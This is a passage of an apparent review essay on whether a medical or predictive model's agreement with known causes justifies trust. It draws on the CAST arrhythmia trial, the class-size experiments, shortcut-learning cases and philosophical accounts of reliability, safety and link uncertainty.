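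Explanations have sometimes improved decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that they raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, without measurably reducing users' ability to override wrong advice. The 95% interval runs from no improvement to 33%, so the effect may be very small. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. One of these 11 varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice.

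Most of these experiments compared giving people an explanation with giving them none, so they show little about whether people respond to causal agreement in particular. Kayser's and Lakkaraju's experiments are more relevant because they varied what the explanations contained. In both, a reassuring explanation could increase unwarranted acceptance of a model or an answer.

### Faults that experts have found

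Comparing the features a model uses with expert knowledge has exposed faults. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, without anyone selecting the variables first. A closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. Such visits presumably happen because staff or relatives already expect the patient to die, so the model could misjudge patients' chances if visiting habits changed. An expert can see this risk without data from a second hospital.

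Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2016 demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them. The developers of the pneumonia model noticed that it had learned the wrong sign for asthma. In all of these cases, people were examining the model itself, and the fault was easy to recognise once they saw it. A doctor diagnosing a patient may not stop to examine the model.

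An explanation may prompt useful caution even when it doesn't reveal a fault. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians found cases more difficult when they had AI recommendations with explanations. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have led clinicians to consider more factors, especially when the explanations conflicted with their own understanding of the patient.

Users may also do better if they can correct a model's reasons as well as read them. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested this with concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts. Experts who could only read the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right in only about 70% of cases, so at least 11% of their decisions matched a wrong prediction. Experts who could change the concepts agreed with its initial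 predictions 66% of the time and made more accurate decisions. Laypeople who could change the concepts came to agree with the model more, but their accuracy improved only with an inaccurate model.

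## How far causal knowledge can serve as the standard

Experts can catch a model's faults by comparing it with what they know only if that knowledge is correct and holds where the model is used. Either condition can fail. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs based on a causal explanation of sudden death after heart attacks. When researchers tested the drugs, they found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. A good experiment in Tennessee showed that smaller classes help children learn, but California then spent over a billion dollars a year on smaller classes without clear benefit.

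### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack die suddenly later, when the heart loses its rhythm. Survivors often have premature beats, which are extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with more of them are more likely to die. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) explains that earlier studies had found this link between premature beats and death however well the heart pumped. Doctors reasoned that premature beats set off the fatal rhythms, so a drug that suppressed the beats should save lives. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from two Japanese medical societies, notes that doctors prescribed such drugs without verified evidence that the drugs reduced deaths.

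Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, block the sodium channels that help start each heartbeat. American regulators had approved them for life-threatening heart rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. According to Maloney, the manufacturers marketed them vigorously and estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with plans to enrol 4,400 patients. Patients had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried the study drugs, which also included a third, moricizine. By the end of March 1989, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had been recruited, and 1,727 of them had their premature beats suppressed by one of the drugs. Only these 1,727 were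 then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo.

In April 1989, the safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5, which means about one extra death for every 22 patients treated for an average of ten months. The investigators stopped both drugs. The final count, whose totals appear in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was:

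| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **63** | **26** |

The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent, and the investigators couldn't explain why.

The trial continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes protocol changes meant to enrol patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems, who presumably had more to gain. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who didn't receive it. The investigators stopped this trial early too and concluded that the treatment was "not only ineffective but also harmful" (quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac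 Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II*, 2010).

These results don't prove that premature beats are harmless. The beats may be only a proxy for heart damage, or they may cause some deaths while the drugs cause more deaths in another way. The trial results can't show which explanation is right because the drugs do more than suppress premature beats. Testing whether the beats cause deaths would require an intervention that only suppressed them. Maloney adds that beta blockers, a different type of heart drug, improve survival in such patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats.

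Suppose that in 1988 an auditor had checked a model that predicted death after a heart attack from the number of premature heartbeats. The auditor would probably have approved the model because it relied on what was then accepted as a cause of death. The model might also have predicted well in untreated patients, whether or not premature beats were a cause. But once encainide had suppressed patients' premature beats, the model would have predicted a lower risk of death, although the drug raised that risk.

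### Acting on associations without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that mistaken beliefs about causes are common enough in medicine to undermine the demand for models that doctors can explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial those who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most were based on a theory of how the disease works.

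Treatments can also work well when nobody knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. London cites Aristotle's remark that people with experience but no theory often do better than people with theory alone. He concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, trust in a model should depend on careful tests of its accuracy on a specific task, and that preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to explain can lead to deaths.

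His examples are strong evidence against judging a model by untested mechanisms. They are weaker evidence against judging it by causal knowledge in general, because the trials that refuted these theories also produced causal knowledge. We know that aspirin relieves pain, even if we don't know how. An auditor who compares a model with effects measured in trials therefore has a more reliable standard than one who compares it with a textbook mechanism. However, trials cover only a small share of the features in a typical medical model, and some features, such as age, can't be randomised.

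London also defends the pneumonia model that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. He argues that if the records had described each patient's treatment in enough detail, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But few asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care, so even detailed records would have contained few cases to learn this from.

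### The Russo–Williamson thesis

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. Evidence of a mechanism helps to rule out a hidden confounder as the source of the correlation. Data on outcomes are needed to reveal when a real mechanism has no overall benefit because another mechanism outweighs it, as may have happened with encainide and flecainide.

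The main objection to the thesis is that doctors have established causal claims without knowing the mechanism, as they did with aspirin. A defender can reply that the thesis requires evidence only that some mechanism exists, not details of how it works. But a large, well-run trial already provides that evidence, since a drug that changes outcomes must do so somehow. Requiring evidence of a mechanism then adds little to a good trial. If the thesis instead requires the details, it implies that doctors didn't know aspirin relieves pain until they learned how it does so.

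The thesis is more helpful where a trial is impossible. Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for decades, so evidence of how smoke damages lung tissue helped answer the suggestion that a genotype caused both smoking and cancer. Auditors are often in this position, because most of the causes they compare with a model's features were identified in observational studies.

### Causal laws under local arrangements

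Even a well-established causal claim may not hold everywhere. Nancy Cartwright (2009), in *How To Do Things With Causes*, argues that most causal laws depend on what she calls a nomological machine, an arrangement of parts stable enough to produce regular behaviour. For example, pressing the accelerator lever makes almost any car speed up, but only because of how the car's parts are arranged. Pressing most levers doesn't move the object they are attached to.

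Her main example is class size. Thompson (2009), in *How to tell when efficacy will NOT translate into effectiveness*, describes a four-year experiment in Tennessee with about 7,000 children in 79 schools. Researchers randomly assigned children and teachers to classes of 13 to 17, classes of 22 to 25, or classes of 22 to 25 with an extra teaching assistant. Children in the small classes did better in reading and maths, especially if they were poor or from minority groups. Laws and subsidies for smaller classes became popular afterwards, and Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, counts at least 24 states that have adopted them.

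In 1996, California began paying school districts for each pupil in a small class, at a cost of about $1.6 billion a year. According to Cartwright, in *Will Your Policy Work?*, the law passed in the spring and many schools had smaller classes by the autumn. The state needed 18,400 more teachers, an increase of 28%. Many of the new teachers were poorly qualified, and the least qualified often ended up in the most disadvantaged schools. Some schools also took rooms from other activities that helped children learn.

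Cartwright uses two formulas to explain how a true causal law can mislead a policymaker. Let A be a small class, R a good reading score, and K one arrangement of all the other causes of reading scores. Small classes help under arrangement K if

P(R | A, K) > P(R | not A, K)

But introducing small classes may change the other causes, producing a new arrangement L and new probabilities P′. The policy works only if

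P′(R | A, L) > P(R | not A, K)

Suppose that a small class raises a pupil's score by 2 points whoever teaches it, and that an unqualified teacher lowers it by 10. If California increases its number of teachers by 28% and fills all the new posts with unqualified teachers, they make up 0.28/1.28, or about 22%, of all teachers. The average score then changes by 2 − 0.22 × 10 = −0.2 points. A model that had learned the correct effect of class size in Tennessee would have predicted a gain of 2 points.

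California is weaker evidence than many accounts suggest. Cartwright writes that the programme generally failed to improve results, but Thompson notes that the official evaluation was inconclusive. The state introduced small classes so quickly that too few schools with large classes remained for comparison. The shortage of teachers is better established than its effect on reading. Tennessee itself later gave its 17 poorest districts money for smaller classes, and an analysis of their test scores found no evidence of improvement. The districts may not have reduced class sizes at all, so the result doesn't show that the causal law failed there.

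Thompson distinguishes obstacles that already exist in the new place from those that the policy creates. The policy created the teacher shortage, and he thinks planners should find obstacles of this kind easier to predict because they control how the policy begins. The same applies to a hospital that starts using a model, since its staff are well placed to ask how doctors will respond to the predictions.

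### Stability and extrapolation

Causal knowledge can still help with prediction if Cartwright's argument is right, because some causal relations hold much more widely than others. Joyce and Cartwright's *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice* contrasts aspirin, which relieves headaches in very different people and circumstances, with educational programmes, whose effects usually depend on the school.

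The philosopher James Woodward calls this property stability. A causal relation is more stable if it holds across a wider range of background conditions, but a relation can be causal without being very stable. If changing class size changes reading scores in some schools, class size is a cause there, even if the effect disappears where good teachers are scarce. Nastl and Hardt's benchmarks apparently included unstable causes, such as birthplace.

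Cartwright counts Woodward among her opponents because she doubts that testing for stability is enough. Such tests show where a relation has held, but knowing what produces the relation helps predict where it will fail. She also argues that if stability is what makes a relation useful, a stable association is as useful as a stable causal law. This seems right for prediction without intervention, where a model that relies on a stable symptom has an advantage over one that relies on an unstable cause. Knowing that a feature is a cause then helps only if it gives a reason to expect stability.

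Daniel Steel, another philosopher Cartwright opposes, asks how knowledge of mechanisms can justify applying a result from one population to another. The two populations must be similar in the relevant ways. But if researchers had to know the whole mechanism in the new population, including its outcome, to establish that similarity, they wouldn't need the original study. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

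He tries to escape it by comparing only part of the mechanism. Researchers first work out the steps from cause to effect in the population they have studied. They then compare the two populations only at the steps where a difference is likely, preferably late ones, because an earlier difference that matters will usually show up there. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but has little effect on mice. To find out which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers can compare how each species breaks down the toxin and how much damage it leaves in DNA. These comparisons, which don't require feeding people the toxin, show that humans are more like rats.

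The method already requires some knowledge of the new population, because it depends on knowing where the populations are likely to differ. It can also miss a difference if the cause acts through a second path that bypasses the steps compared. In the arrhythmia trial, for example, the drugs suppressed premature beats, a late step in the supposed mechanism, but still increased deaths.

Joyce and Cartwright recommend gathering local evidence on whether the new setting allows the causal process to happen, whether the other factors it needs are present, and whether anything is likely to disrupt it. For example, paying parents to vaccinate their children won't help where there is no clinic within reach. Someone moving a model to a new hospital could ask similar questions about each cause the model relies on. If the model predicts recovery partly from whether a patient received a drug, they could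 check whether the new hospital gives it at the same stage of the disease.

Repeating an experiment elsewhere doesn't always answer such questions. Cartwright describes two trials of workplace safety regulations, one of which found fewer fatal injuries (a standardised difference of −1.4) and the other more (+2.39). She warns that trials with conflicting results often differ in the treatment or in what the control group received. Unless the conflicting results can be explained, an auditor can't tell whether a model of a third workplace should associate the regulations with fewer fatal injuries or more.

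### When experts would draw different graphs

Experts may also disagree about the causal structure behind a single well-established result. Several explanations of the Tennessee experiment would lead to different graphs:

| Proposed path | What it implies for a school with inexperienced teachers |
|---|---|
| small class → pupils take part more → higher scores | smaller classes may still help |
| small class → better teaching → higher scores | smaller classes may help much less |
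| taking part in an experiment → staff try harder → higher scores | smaller classes may not help outside an experiment |

Thompson attributes the first explanation to researchers who found no apparent difference in teaching between small and normal classes, and the second to a review that lists better teaching among eight possible factors. EdNC, an education news site, attributes the third to the economist Caroline Hoxby, who suggests that staff may have wanted to show that small classes work. The first two explanations can both be partly true. But an auditor who accepted only the first might object to a model in which the benefit of small classes depends on the teacher, while an auditor who accepted the second would expect that dependence.

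Two experts can agree about most pairs of variables and still draw different causal graphs. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and for each pair an expert must decide whether there is a direct influence and in which direction. If two experts agree on 90% of pairs, and their disagreements are independent, the chance that they draw the same graph is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 1%. They have a 39% chance of agreeing on all nine pairs that include the target. An auditor who needs only the direct causes of the target should therefore ask experts about those alone, and check whether different experts' answers lead to different verdicts on the model.

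Agreement among experts is reassuring only if their reasons are partly independent. Cardiologists agreed about premature beats, but they had read the same studies. A language model asked to draw the causal graph has the same limitation if it learned from the same literature, and agreement among several such models is not independent confirmation.

### When a mismatch counts against the model

A model that uses a feature missing from the list of causes doesn't necessarily contradict the list. The harder case is a real conflict, such as a known risk factor that lowers the predicted risk. Let q be the probability that the accepted causal claim is true and holds in this population. Let m be the probability that a model trained on these data would conflict with the claim even if it holds, and n the probability that it would if the claim doesn't hold. After seeing a conflict, the probability that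 the claim holds is

qm / [qm + (1 − q)n]

The following numbers are invented, with n = 0.8 throughout:

| Basis of the claim | Could the data easily mislead? | q | m | Probability that the claim holds, given the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial in a similar population | yes | 0.95 | 0.6 | 93% |
| Trial in a similar population | no | 0.95 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Same trial, but conditions here differ | no | 0.57 | 0.1 | 14% |
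| Plausible mechanism, never tested | no | 0.50 | 0.1 | 11% |

The asthma rule resembles the first row because the claim is well supported and the records could easily mislead. This kind of conflict counts against using the model to decide on treatment. The knee-pain study is closer to the last row because there was little evidence that the accepted grade was a good guide to pain.

In the third row, the evidence from the trial is as good as before, but there is only a 60% chance that its result holds in the new setting. If the model conflicts with the accepted claim, the claim may be true in the trial's setting but false in the new one. For example, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result from people who had survived heart attacks to patients with other kinds of heart disease. A model that found no added risk from flecainide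 in those other patients wouldn't contradict the trial.

Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, argue against forcing machine learning in epidemiology to follow accepted causal methods. Those methods require researchers to fix their categories before testing a claim. Machine learning can revise categories and predictions together, and may find useful new concepts. Their example is a model from the AI company DeepMind that predicts sudden kidney injury in hospital patients. Its developers used medical knowledge to identify spurious correlations and improve accuracy, but they weren't testing a causal hypothesis. Broadbent and Grote could find no comparable application to a classic public health problem, so their argument is a reason to investigate when a model's features conflict with known causes, but not to assume that the model has discovered something.

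When a pattern in a model conflicts with an accepted causal claim, an auditor can look for the pattern in data where the suspected distortion can't occur, such as records from hospitals with a different treatment policy. If the pattern disappears, the model is probably at fault. If it persists, the accepted claim becomes more doubtful, though only an intervention can test it directly.

When a model and the experts share an error, no disagreement prompts anyone to investigate it. In 1988, a model trained on the records of untreated heart patients would have matched what cardiologists believed about premature beats, because both were based on the same correlation.

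## Philosophical arguments about reliability and right reasons

Some philosophers judge a model by how often it is right, whatever features it uses, because experts and a model can share an error. Others reply that nobody should rely on a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Much of the dispute is about which cases a model has to get right to count as reliable. If those include cases that haven't come up yet, both sides have reason to examine the model's features.

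### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing how the eye works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally take the same view of machine learning without realising it.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations in 2018 and called their view computational reliabilism. Durán and Karin Jongsma extended it to medical AI in 2021. On this view, someone is justified in believing a computer's output if a reliable computational process produced it. Users don't have to see how the process works, but they need reasons to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek proposed four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis,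 a history of successful or unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge (listed in Schmidt and Blatt 2026, *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*).

Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, later arranged a longer list of "reliability indicators" in three groups:

| Group | Examples | Role of domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness | validation against measured data, reuse of algorithms that worked before | small |
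| Scientific practice | expert knowledge, "knowledge-based integration" | central |
| Social construction of reliability | debate about what evidence is enough and which errors are tolerable | comes in through the people who debate |

Knowledge-based integration is the closest of these to causal agreement. It can come from developers building accepted theories and categories into the algorithm, or from researchers comparing the model's outputs with what their field already knows. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. He imagines a second version that only analyses data and contains no medical theory. Researchers shouldn't accept its proposal at face value, but they could accept it after finding that it fits what they know about how the virus enters cells.

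Comparing outputs with accepted knowledge doesn't involve the model's features, so Durán's view doesn't require causal agreement. This comparison also works better for a single drug, which researchers can study for months, than for thousands of X-rays. A doctor who could check every diagnosis this way would have little need for the model. Durán treats causal agreement as evidence, but not as sufficient, since he says that no single indicator guarantees reliability.

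His main example of a model without such support is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from about 1,850 ID photos. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result was genuine. But the drop shows only that the two sets of photos differed in some consistent way, and any such difference, such as facial expression, would have produced it.

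Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing this network's outputs, however accurate, because they have no connection to any accepted theory of crime. This is hard to reconcile with his definition of a reliable algorithm in *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) as one that produces true outputs most of the time. A network that was right about most people would meet that definition without any theory of crime.

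A better objection is that accuracy on these photos is weak evidence of accuracy in use. About 39% of the photos showed people who were wanted or convicted. Suppose the network classifies 90% of each group correctly. Then 85% of the people it labels criminal in this collection are wanted or convicted, but that share falls to 8% in a population where only 1% of people are. Domain knowledge therefore gives a reason to doubt the network's reliability elsewhere, and a reliabilist can accept this without adding a separate requirement.

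Durán's 2025 chapter also describes reliability as more than a track record: it is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that haven't occurred. If that range for a COVID-19 model includes patients who sit differently in front of the X-ray machine, a reliabilist should also worry about a model that relies on the space above their shoulders.

### Disagreements, users and stakes

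Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, suspect that computational reliabilism presupposes the standards it should provide. A field needs settled standards to judge whether a hospital uses a model properly, or whether experts are right to trust it. Machine learning often unsettles those standards, for example by making it unclear how much weight a judge should give to a computed risk.

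The theory also offers limited help when a doctor and a model disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) concludes that the advice to follow whichever is more reliable doesn't currently settle such disagreements. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the doctor in 80%, on yes-or-no questions and with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right 69% of the time. Always following the model would be better than always following the doctor, but it would still be wrong in almost a third of disagreements. Seeing that the model had relied on a marker at the edge of the image would help the doctor identify some of these errors.

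Schmidt and Blatt argue that the whole process that leads to a belief, including the user, has to be reliable. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may be certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore justify one person's belief and not another's. They also argue that the required level of reliability depends on the moral stakes, which earlier versions of the theory left out.

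*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds another indicator, complementarity, which means that a team of people and AI does better than either would alone. It describes the reasons that reliability provides as "defeasible", meaning that further evidence can overturn them. Evidence that a model relies on a shortcut could do so.

### Vandenburgh's argument from knowledge

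In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that reliability isn't enough for trust. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Their belief about the time is true, and they had good reason to trust a clock. But they don't know the time, because a minute later they would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

In the Blue Bus case, a court has to decide whether the Blue Bus company is liable for a crash. The only evidence is that the company runs 80% of the city's buses. A policy of blaming Blue Bus would be right about 80% of the time, yet most people think this isn't enough to hold the company liable.

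A witness who identifies buses correctly 80% of the time has the same error rate as this evidence, but the witness's report depends on which bus crashed, while the company's market share doesn't. If Blue Bus's share fell to 50%, the policy would be right only half the time, but the witness would still be right 80% of the time.

Vandenburgh thinks that some accurate models provide only the market-share kind of evidence. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never detects it will usually be right, even if its outputs have nothing to do with who is ill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

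1. To trust a model is to treat its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry.
2. We should believe something in this way, or act on it, only if we know it.
3. Knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief couldn't easily have been false.
4. A model that relies on a shortcut produces beliefs that could easily have been false.
5. So we shouldn't trust such a model, even if it is usually right.

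The safety condition compares the actual situation w with similar situations w′. A belief that the model's output is correct is safe if

the output is correct in every w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the model gives the same output

where d measures how different two situations are and ε sets how similar they must be to count. Choosing d is difficult. If a patient sits a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel of the X-ray changes, although the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, no pixel differs, although the situation is very different.

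Vandenburgh prefers to count a situation as similar if it is likely enough where the model is used. Suppose a model mistakes every case of SARS for COVID-19 but makes no other errors. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every 1,000 COVID-19 patients, a positive result is almost never wrong. If there is one for every four, 20% of positive results are wrong, and even the correct ones are unsafe because a SARS case is likely enough to count as a similar situation.

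This reading causes trouble for the fourth step. Vandenburgh describes a model that tells gulls from warblers by whether the background is water or land. He calls it unsafe because someone could replace the gull with a warbler and keep the water, even if such pictures hardly ever occur. But when he discusses deliberate attacks on a model, he holds that only likely attacks matter. By that standard, the bird model is safe wherever warblers rarely appear over water. Safety then comes close to reliability for each kind of output where the model is used, which a reliabilist can accept. If unlikely swaps count, safety demands more than reliability, but Vandenburgh needs to explain why a hospital should reject a model because of cases that will almost never occur there.

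The second step is also open to doubt. Doctors treat suspected meningitis before the test results arrive because waiting could be fatal, so they act on a probability without knowing the diagnosis. Vandenburgh could answer that they know the risk is high. But then only the belief about the risk needs to be safe, and a model can estimate risks well even when individual outcomes are uncertain.

### Whether safety requires causes

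Vandenburgh wants models to rely on "the right causal features", but his safety condition doesn't require a model to use causes. A nurse who weighs a patient in a wheelchair and subtracts the wheelchair's weight doesn't use any cause of the patient's weight, yet the result couldn't easily be wrong as long as the scale works.

Relying on a direct cause doesn't guarantee safety either. In the artificial lung cancer data, 86% of smokers have cancer. A model that predicts cancer for every smoker uses a direct cause and correctly treats it as raising the risk. Yet for any smoker with cancer there are similar smokers without it, so even a correct prediction could easily have been false. The prediction resembles the verdict against Blue Bus. A positive biopsy usually supports a much safer belief, although the tumour cells it detects are an effect of the disease.

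Nor does safety require a model to ignore everything else. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that must report whether x is 0 or 1. A second feature, y, is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with x. The model calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. An explanation of its answer for x = y = 1 would reasonably mention y, but the answer is correct for all four combinations of x and y. If the threshold were 1.1, the same formula would give the wrong answer whenever x = 1 and y = 0. An auditor therefore has to find out whether an irrelevant feature can change the output, and Vandenburgh concludes that its appearance in an explanation is only defeasible evidence of a fault.

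Safety requires a connection between features and target that holds in all the situations that could easily arise. This is close to what Woodward calls stability, which effects and proxies can have as well as causes.

### Krishnan's case against requiring interpretability

If trusting a model required its features to match known causes, people would seem to need some way of interpreting the model. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 against requiring interpretability. According to Grote and colleagues, she holds that people can justify using a model without knowing how it works inside, but she makes two exceptions. One is scientific discovery, where the model's inner logic may suggest new hypotheses. The other is public trust, because many people believe they need to know this logic to judge whether a model is trustworthy.

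Grote and colleagues doubt the exception for discovery. They argue that later experiments determine whether a hypothesis is good, so it doesn't matter whether the model really used the pattern that inspired it. They also point out a regress that supports Krishnan's main claim. An explanation method can be unreliable, as with the attribution errors described earlier, so someone who uses it to judge a model has to test the method first. If testing is unavoidable, it may be simpler to test the model.

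However, an auditor can check causal agreement by changing the model's inputs, without interpreting the model. And accuracy tests justify confidence only in conditions like those tested. Krishnan's argument therefore works well against making interpretability a general requirement, but it doesn't show that information about features is worthless where test cases are missing.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a similar position in *Justifiability and AI*. Like London, they point out that people trust drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work, and they add that this trust depends on the institutions that test and approve the drugs. They conclude that people can trust a model they can't explain if it is reliable and there is a good ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

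To show that understanding isn't enough for trust, they imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs. It weighs all the proper factors, but reduces the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth for anyone who drives a red sports car. People who learned this would trust the algorithm less. The example also shows why features are worth examining. If one patient in 1,000 drives such a car, the rule affects roughly one allocation in 10,000, so an ordinary test of the results would probably miss it, but anyone who read the list of factors would notice it immediately.

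### Link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not the model's opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

Her first example is a completely transparent model. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling used two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of different races. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model showed how mild preferences could produce segregation, but it didn't explain segregation in any real city until later studies found some evidence that such preferences influence where people live.

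Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Outside evidence for the link | What people can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, from images of moles | extensive: doctors already diagnose by appearance | why a particular mole needs a biopsy |
| 78 medical conditions, from hospital records | partial | that prediction from records is possible, and which patterns to investigate |
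| Sexual orientation, from photos on dating sites | weak, and some evidence against | little about the origins of sexual orientation |

The network that used hospital records was surprisingly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the network partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a proxy for disease. The developers of the network that predicted sexual orientation presented it as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although it also used grooming and the way people pose for dating photos.

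Sullivan's claim is about understanding, so it doesn't imply that a network with high link uncertainty predicts badly. Her account also still requires information about features. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), she says that the evidence has to support the high-level features a model relies on, which someone must first identify.

That weakens the melanoma example. Dermatologists have good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates melanoma, but this doesn't show that a given network uses the same aspects of the mole's appearance. The audit of five skin-lesion classifiers found that they also relied on the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image.

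Sullivan adds that the amount of evidence needed depends on how serious an error would be, and that whether a feature is acceptable can depend on more than causes. She imagines a postcode that predicts cancer because of an old toxic waste site, and also predicts arrest because of how the police work there. A doctor may reasonably use the postcode to decide who needs screening, but a judge who used it to refuse parole would be treating a person according to what their neighbours did.

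### What a causal explanation from a model would take

Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that low link uncertainty doesn't by itself produce new causal explanations. One of his examples is PkANN, a network that predicts how matter is distributed in the universe. It reproduces the results of physics-based simulations to within 1%, and much faster. But the network only outputs numbers, and the explanation for the distribution still comes from the physics in the simulations.

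According to Buijsman, a causal explanation requires a causal graph and an estimate of how strongly each cause acts. Machine learning can help with both, but only if researchers design it for the purpose. Graphs learned from data alone are often wrong. One neural-network method correctly identified one causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35.

Estimating the strength of a cause is hard because other variables influence who receives it. Suppose doctors give sicker patients more of a drug. Let X be the severity of the illness, T the dose and Y the later symptoms, each measured from its average:

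T = X + noise

Y = −T + 2X + noise

All the variables on the right except T are independent and have variance 1. Each extra unit of the drug reduces symptoms by 1, but a regression of symptoms on dose alone gives a slope of 0, because sicker patients get higher doses. Buijsman describes a remedy called double machine learning. One model predicts the dose from severity, another predicts symptoms from severity, and researchers then compare the two models' errors. Here the unpredicted part of the symptoms falls by 1 for each unit of unpredicted dose, which is the true effect. The comparison uses data the models weren't trained on, so that overfitting doesn't distort it.

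The method needs a correct graph, since it can adjust only for variables that someone has identified and measured. The pneumonia model, by contrast, is an ordinary predictive model, and even a perfect summary of how it works would still show asthma as lowering the risk of death. Buijsman regards such summaries as candidate explanations for researchers to test through interventions.

### How much a passed check is worth

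Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether a model is sound or relies on a shortcut, and an auditor checks whether its features match known causes. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass:

odds of soundness after a pass = odds before × (share of sound models that pass / share of shortcut models that pass)

When a model fails a check, the calculation uses the shares of models that fail instead of the shares that pass. In the table, which uses invented numbers, 90% of sound models pass. The lenient check also passes 60% of shortcut models, while the strict check passes 20%.

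| Confidence before the check | Check | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | lenient | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | strict | 82% | 11% |
| 90% | lenient | 93% | 69% |
| 90% | strict | 98% | 53% |

Passing the lenient check is only weak evidence that a model is sound, because most shortcut models pass too. Failing it is much stronger evidence of a problem, since few sound models fail, so such a check is more useful for finding models to investigate than for approving them.

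Failing the strict check is weaker evidence against a model if the accepted list of causes is incomplete, as it may have been for knee pain. If only half of sound models pass, a failure lowers confidence from 50% to 38%, rather than to 11%, and a pass raises it from 50% to only 71%.

The stakes determine how confident the hospital must be before using a model. If using a shortcut model does nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the hospital should use the model only when it is more than 90% confident that the model is sound. If the hospital starts at even odds, a pass on either check would not make it that confident. A hospital that is already 90% confident after other tests would use the model only if it then passed.

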